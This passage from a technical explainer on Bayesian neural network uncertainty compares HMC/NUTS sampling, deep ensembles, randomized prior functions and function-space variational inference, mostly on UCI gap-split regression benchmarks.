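A perfect simulation would keep $H$ constant, so every move would be accepted. The third step corrects for the error from the finite step size, and in the long run the recorded weights follow the exact posterior. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a popular version, ends each path when it starts to turn back, so the user doesn't have to choose the path length.

In the cubic problem, the height $c$ of the tent affects $U$ only through the prior, so $U$ is almost flat in that direction. A single push can therefore change $c$ a lot while the gradient keeps the other weights close to values that fit the data. Nobody has to decide in advance which weights should vary together. The recorded values of $c$ have standard deviation $\tau$, so the curves at $x = 0$ have standard deviation $2\tau$.

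### Narrow valleys and separate modes

Each step of a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulation needs a gradient over the whole training set. One draw can take hundreds of steps because the path has to be long enough to cross the posterior in its widest direction, but the simulation becomes unstable if a step is longer than about twice the posterior's standard deviation in its narrowest direction.

In the linearised one-unit network, these standard deviations are about 0.07 and 1. Steps must be shorter than 0.14, and a path needs a length of about 1.6 to produce a fresh value in the wide direction, so one draw takes at least 11 steps. If the noise were ten times smaller, it would take about 110. Sampling therefore needs more computation when the data are accurate, which is a problem for a dataset like naval. More weights also increase the computation, because each contributes to the energy error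 and the steps must shrink to keep the acceptance rate up.

Neural network posteriors also have many separate peaks, called *modes*. Reordering the 50 units of a hidden layer leaves the function unchanged, so every solution has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ identical copies, and a sampler needs to visit only one of them. Modes with different functions matter because two networks might fit the data equally well but make different predictions in the gap. To get from one such mode to another, the ball has to roll over the barrier between them. If the barrier is 20 nats high and only the energy in that direction counts, fewer than one push in a hundred million is strong enough.

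A chain of draws can miss much of the uncertainty away from the data even when it predicts well near the data. *Scaling Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks with Symmetric Splitting* (2020) compares several ways of processing the data in parts, using a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. All reached similar test log likelihoods, but their acceptance rates varied considerably. The version with a higher acceptance rate moved around more and showed more uncertainty about the function outside the range of the data.

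### Chains that start from trained networks

By 2026, a different workflow had made sampling much faster. Researchers first train several networks in the ordinary way, then run a chain from each in parallel and pool the draws. Training quickly finds weights that fit the data, which a chain started from untrained weights might take very long to reach, and different starting networks can cover different modes. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling from a good start now takes about as long as the training before it. With older methods and software, it took 10 to 100 times as long.

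Many of the new samplers also estimate gradients from small batches of data, and some leave out the accept-or-reject step. Both changes introduce errors. Sommer and Rügamer argue that these errors matter less than poor starting points or too few draws, provided the steps are small enough. They acknowledge that small-batch samplers are very sensitive to settings such as step size and batch size.

Their main regression example is the UCI airfoil dataset, with a network of three hidden layers of 16 units. They compared sampling from 1 and 10 chains, with 1,000 draws per chain, against mean-field variational inference, the Laplace approximation, and ensembles of 10 and 35 networks. All methods ran on ten processor cores. Sampling gave the best test log likelihood for the time spent. An ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain, and training it took longer. This is good evidence that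 exploring the neighbourhood of one trained network can be more useful than training dozens of others, at least on a small problem. The comparison did not separately score predictions in the gaps between training regions.

Sommer and Rügamer also collected results for four much larger models. Three of them were image classifiers:

| Model and dataset | Weights sampled | Compared with | Its test log likelihood | Sampling |
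|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Deep ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged weights | −0.56 | −0.31 |

The fourth and largest model was Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, of which researchers sampled 218 million. Sampling raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, but the loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40.

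Prediction is now the computationally demanding part. Ten chains with 1,000 draws each give 10,000 networks, and each must process every new input. Even when ten cores share the work, predictions can take up to 1,000 times as long as with one network. Sommer and Rügamer call for research on compressing the draws into a smaller set.

Pooling the chains also gives the modes the wrong weights. Each chain stays near its starting network, so each mode counts according to how often training found it instead of how much posterior probability it has. Where the modes predict different values in a gap, the width of the error bar depends on these weights. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network and that sampling remains an approximation, but they defend it as a better approximation than the alternatives.

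### Is HMC a safe gold standard?

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that HMC takes too much computation and is too unreliable to serve as the reference for other methods. They fitted networks to 500 noisy observations of $x^2\sin(10x)$, using NUTS, a form of HMC, and mean-field variational inference. In networks with one hidden layer, NUTS predicted more accurately, but its intervals for the function were too narrow, and the problem got worse in wider networks. One NUTS run with 20 hidden ReLUs took as long as 35 mean-field runs. Going from one hidden layer to six multiplied the time by more than 15 with ReLUs and more than 30 with sigmoid units.

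They then withheld the data at both ends of the input range. There, the NUTS intervals for wide networks almost never contained the true function. This is extrapolation rather than a gap between training regions, but a method that is supposed to be exact shouldn't be so confident in either place. Averaging several NUTS runs didn't help.

They suggest that the chains failed to explore the posterior. The time measurements and the loss of accuracy in deeper ReLU networks support this. But their prior may be partly responsible. As written, the prior on the noise standard deviation is half-normal with scale 0.001, though the true value is 0.25. With 500 observations, the most probable noise level under this prior is only about 0.07, even for a network that matches the true function exactly. The error bars for the function would then be too narrow even with perfect sampling, since their width at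 the data is roughly proportional to the assumed noise.

So the experiment doesn't show whether the sampler or the model was at fault. But error bars aren't necessarily right just because they were computed with HMC. The two-cluster reference results described earlier are more trustworthy because they were checked independently.

### NUTS on gap splits

Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *ELBOing Stein*, tested NUTS on a version of the UCI gap splits. They withheld the middle tenth along each input instead of the middle third, which makes the gaps much narrower. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs and an unknown noise variance. These are test log likelihoods, with mean-field variational inference and MAP for comparison:

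| Dataset | NUTS, standard | NUTS, gap | Mean-field, standard | Mean-field, gap | MAP, standard | MAP, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boston | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.6 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −5.2 |
| concrete | −2.7 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −3.5 | −3.9 | −8.6 |
| energy | −0.5 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −2.4 | −1.3 | −7.4 |
| yacht | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −2.2 | −78.9 |
| naval | 3.2 | −1,094.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
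| wine | −27.0 | −62.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 |

On the first four datasets, NUTS had the best scores on both kinds of split, and its scores fell by at most 1.6 nats in the gaps, as one would hope from averaging over the posterior. The scores for mean-field inference also fell little, but partly because its error bars were already wide. On the standard splits of the energy dataset, its RMSE was 2.1, compared with 0.3 for NUTS.

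On the naval data, the predictions collapsed as well as the error bars. NUTS had an average RMSE of 0.7 in the gaps, although all the outputs lie between 0.95 and 1. Predicting any constant in that range would have given an RMSE of at most 0.05. The narrower gap wasn't hard for neural networks in general, since MAP scored as well there as on the standard splits.

On wine, NUTS did badly even without a gap, with a typical error about seven times its error bar. Averaging over an exact posterior would rarely be that overconfident on ordinary data, so the chains had probably not converged. Rønning and colleagues started their chains from small random weights, and starting from trained networks might avoid both failures. It would be valuable to test this on the gap splits, because the airfoil and image results can't show whether it works.

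### Why an ensemble may disagree in a gap

A deep ensemble trains $M$ networks from different random starts and uses the variance of their outputs as a measure of function uncertainty. In the one-weight model without weight decay, each network keeps its starting value of $c$, so the variance comes from the random starts. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 2, the ensemble's outputs have a standard deviation of 4 at $x = 0$, the same as the exact posterior for a prior with $\tau = 2$.

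But that agreement is a coincidence, because people choose random starting weights to make training run smoothly, not to describe how far the function might stray in a gap. Weight decay then removes the spread. If each step shrinks $c$ by 0.1%, the standard deviation at $x = 0$ falls from 4 to 1.5 after 1,000 steps and to 0.03 after 5,000. The ensemble then shows almost no uncertainty because every network has moved to the same MAP estimate, even though the posterior hasn't changed.

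Real networks have movable kinks and many different minima, so their predictions can still differ after long training with weight decay, but nothing in the loss encourages this. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, explains that computing an ensemble's spread involves no comparison with the training inputs. If the networks reach similar solutions, the error bar is narrow even when they are all wrong. The estimate is also noisy when the ensemble is small. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation is typically off by about 24% with ten networks and 35% with five.

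Ensembles do well near the training data. *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks* (2022) found that ensembles had the best combination of accuracy and coverage on test points from the same distribution as the training data. They also came closest to an HMC reference in weight space. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Farris, Artrith and colleagues compared ensembles with variational Bayesian networks for predicting the energies of titanium dioxide structures and small organic molecules. Ensembles did better on most measures, though not on calibration error. Farris and colleagues also warn that ensembles can be overconfident about atomic structures that the training data represent poorly.

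Results on the UCI gap splits are less clear. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports a log likelihood of −2.33 for a deep ensemble on the standard splits of the Boston dataset and −2.77 on its gap splits. Boston is a weak test because single networks don't fail on its gap splits either. Across the UCI data as a whole, ensembling had a less clear benefit than on larger datasets.

#### Pushing the networks apart

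Stein variational gradient descent keeps the networks in a group different by pushing their weights away from each other while moving them towards higher posterior density. With only one network, it reduces to MAP.

Rønning and colleagues tested it with five networks on a curve observed in two separate clusters. The error bars between the clusters were much narrower with 100 hidden units than with 5, whereas a NUTS reference still showed uncertainty there. This is probably because a force between weights doesn't stop networks with very different weights from computing nearly the same curve.

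Their own method replaces each network in the group with a Gaussian distribution over networks. With 5 hidden units per network, the original method needed 8 networks to match five of these Gaussians between the clusters, and with 100 hidden units, even 256 networks were not enough. The new method also did not collapse on the naval or wine datasets. But on the energy dataset it scored −12.6 in the gaps, compared with −0.8 on the standard splits, so it doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence.

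### Adding a fixed random function

A more direct way to keep an ensemble uncertain is to build a fixed random function $g_i$ into each network and train a correction $f_i$ so that the sum $f_i + g_i$ fits the data. At the training points, the correction has to equal the outputs minus $g_i$, so the randomness cancels. In a gap, no data constrain the correction, and it passes smoothly from one side to the other.

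Suppose it crosses the gap in a straight line, and write $I[\cdot]$ for drawing a straight line between the two edges. The prediction in the gap is then

$$I[y - g_i](x) + g_i(x) = I[y](x) + \big(g_i(x) - I[g_i](x)\big).$$

The first term is the same for every network. The bracketed term is how far the random function departs from a straight line across the gap, and the spread of that term across networks is the function uncertainty.

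A Gaussian process provides convenient random functions. A common kernel is

$$k(x, x') = s^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the *length scale*, the distance over which function values stop resembling each other. For the gap from −2 to 2 in the cubic problem, the standard deviation at $x = 0$, as a fraction of the prior standard deviation $s$, is:

| Length scale $\ell$ | Random function with a straight-line correction | Exact Gaussian process, noiseless data at the two edges |
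|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The crude recipe comes close to the exact answer in each row. Almost all of the prior uncertainty remains in the gap when the length scale is short, because the random function bends freely there. Little remains when the length scale is long, because the function is nearly straight and the correction cancels it.

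For a model that is linear in its weights, a small extension makes the recipe exact. Give every copy its own random prior weights $w_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha I)$ and outputs $\tilde Y$ with fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added, and penalise the size of the correction $w - w_0$. In the notation of the Bayesian last layer, the solution is

$$w = V\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top \tilde Y + \frac1\alpha w_0\right).$$

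Its mean is $\bar w$, and its covariance is $V\big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi + \tfrac1\alpha I\big)V = V$, so each trained copy is a draw from the exact posterior. Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, so this result motivates the method for them but doesn't guarantee exact posterior draws.

### Which random functions survive training?

The usual choice for $g_i$ is a randomly initialised ReLU network. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this choice on their three tight clusters of points, with inputs between 0 and 10. Both a plain ensemble of ten networks and an ensemble with random ReLU functions became confident between the clusters, even though their predictions there were wrong.

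The random ReLU functions were almost straight lines over this range, so the bracket above was close to zero. This is to be expected, because if the first layer's input weights and biases are Gaussian with equal variances, half of the kinks lie between −1 and 1 and only 12% between 2 and 10. Adding randomness to an ensemble therefore doesn't help if the training data also determine the random functions.

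Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the ReLU functions with *random Fourier functions*, sums of cosine waves,

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac2m}\sum_{j=1}^m \cos(\omega_j^\top x + b_j),$$

with $m = 1{,}024$. They drew the phases $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and each frequency $\omega_j$ from a Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\ell$. For large $m$, such a function behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process with the kernel above. It varies throughout the input range, and its uncertainty survived between the clusters and grew with distance from them.

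#### Results on the UCI gap splits

They then compared the methods on eight UCI datasets, using the AUROC for badly predicted gap points described earlier. The inputs ranged from 0 to 1. The plain ensemble also gave every training point a random weight in each network, to make the networks more varied.

| Dataset | Plain ensemble | Random ReLU functions | Random Fourier, $\ell = 0.25$ | Random Fourier, $\ell = 0.5$ |
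|---|---|---|---|---|
| concrete | 0.762 | 0.869 | 0.924 | 0.884 |
| energy | 0.896 | 0.816 | 0.847 | 0.856 |
| kin8nm | 0.575 | 0.537 | 0.603 | 0.593 |
| naval | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| power | 0.557 | 0.608 | 0.907 | 0.802 |
| protein | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| wine | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.625 |
| yacht | 0.922 | 0.907 | 0.976 | 0.956 |
| Mean | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.802 |
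| Mean correlation of uncertainty with error | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.191 |

Random Fourier functions have the best average AUROC, mostly because of their results on power, protein, wine and concrete. They have little or no advantage on naval and energy, the two datasets on which single networks fail catastrophically. All four methods separate the points almost perfectly on naval, and the plain ensemble does best on energy.

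In the last row, by contrast, the plain ensemble does best, because its uncertainty matches the size of the errors better than that of any other method in the table. On Power, for example, the Fourier functions with $\ell = 0.25$ have an AUROC of 0.907, but the correlation between their uncertainty and the error is only 0.015. Their uncertainty is higher in the gap but contains almost no information about where the predictions are wrong.

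This is because Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained the corrections only to cancel the random functions at the training inputs, and used a separate network to predict the outputs. The uncertainty therefore depends on the positions of the inputs and not on the outputs. The members of an ensemble trained on the outputs can also disagree more where the function is hard to learn. The error comparison is weaker because the true functions behind the UCI data are unknown, so Diaz-Bone and colleagues used the predictions of a network trained on all the data, including the gap, in their place.

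On the generated data, where the true function is known, the correlation was 0.68 for Fourier functions with $\ell = 0.5$, 0.41 for the plain ensemble and 0.39 for random ReLU functions. The two methods that were overconfident between the clusters still had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.995. Even a slight rise in uncertainty away from the data can produce a high AUROC, so the AUROCs on naval don't prove that an ensemble would avoid the very large log likelihood losses seen there.

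### Variational inference over functions

Wild and colleagues also start from a Gaussian process prior, but they don't need to train many networks. A neural network supplies the mean prediction, and a separate formula supplies the function variance:

$$r(x, x) = k(x, x) - k_Z(x)^\top K_Z^{-1} k_Z(x) + k_Z(x)^\top S\, k_Z(x).$$

Here $Z$ is a small sample of the training inputs, $k_Z(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and those inputs, $K_Z$ holds the kernel values among them, and $S$ is a matrix fitted in training. The first two terms are the prior variance minus the part that the inputs in $Z$ explain, as in the exact Gaussian process formula. The last term adds back uncertainty about the function's values at those inputs.

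The kernel values are close to zero far from every input in $Z$, so the variance there returns to its prior value $s^2$. The inputs in $Z$ come from the training data, so none of them lies in a gap. If $Z$ contains only the two edges of the cubic gap and $S = 0$, the formula gives exactly the last column of the length-scale table.

Training balances the fit to the data against the distance between the fitted distribution over functions and the prior. Mean-field inference measures that distance with the KL divergence, which can be infinite between distributions over functions, even when the distributions are sensible choices. Wild and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is always finite and has an explicit formula for the Gaussian distributions they use.

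In practice, Wild and colleagues calculate it from the training inputs, so this objective also has no term for the gap. Mean-field networks lose their in-between uncertainty under such an objective, but here the kernel restores the prior variance far from the data, regardless of the mean. In their plots, the error bars widened in regions without observations. They also report that a test with two inputs showed none of the problems that Foong and colleagues found in mean-field inference and dropout.

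On the UCI datasets, the method had the best average rank among the approximate methods compared and the best score on four of nine datasets. The datasets were split 90/10 at random, so the result shows only that the method fits and predicts well near the data. Wild and colleagues note that inverting $K_Z$ can be numerically unstable, and that the predicted distribution at any input is always a single Gaussian, even if the plausible functions fall into two separate groups.

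### Choosing a distance and a length scale

All these function priors require the user to specify which inputs are similar and how quickly the function can change between them. This may be easy with one input and a known physical process, but it is much harder with many inputs.

In the earlier example of 5,000 points in an eight-dimensional cube, a typical point's nearest neighbour was about 0.3 away. If only that neighbour mattered and its value were known exactly, the remaining standard deviation would be 87% of the prior value for a length scale of $\ell = 0.25$, 55% for $\ell = 0.5$ and 29% for $\ell = 1$. More distant neighbours reduce these percentages, but a short length scale can still leave wide error bars at ordinary inputs, while a long one can remove the uncertainty in a gap between training regions.

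Distance from the training data can also be a poor guide to uncertainty. Lorsung placed gaps along inputs that were strongly correlated with the output, because a gap along an irrelevant input is no reason for greater uncertainty. With one length scale for all inputs, the uncertainty rises in both kinds of gap. Wild and colleagues use a separate length scale for each input, so that a long one can give an irrelevant input little effect. But a dataset with 14 inputs then needs 14 length scales, and the training regions on either side of a gap may contain little evidence about how the function changes inside it. For images, the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity.

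The benefit also depends on how overconfident the model already was. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) adjusts the prior so that uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Across five UCI gap datasets, the adjustment helped more on those where variational inference was strongly overconfident, such as naval.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale in their reinforcement learning experiments by trying 1, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 in each environment and keeping the value that gave the best exploration. The best value was 1 in three environments and 7.5 in the other two, so no single default would have suited all five. A program that explores can learn from a bad choice because it keeps collecting new data. Someone with a fixed dataset that has a gap in the middle can't get that feedback, even from the validation data.
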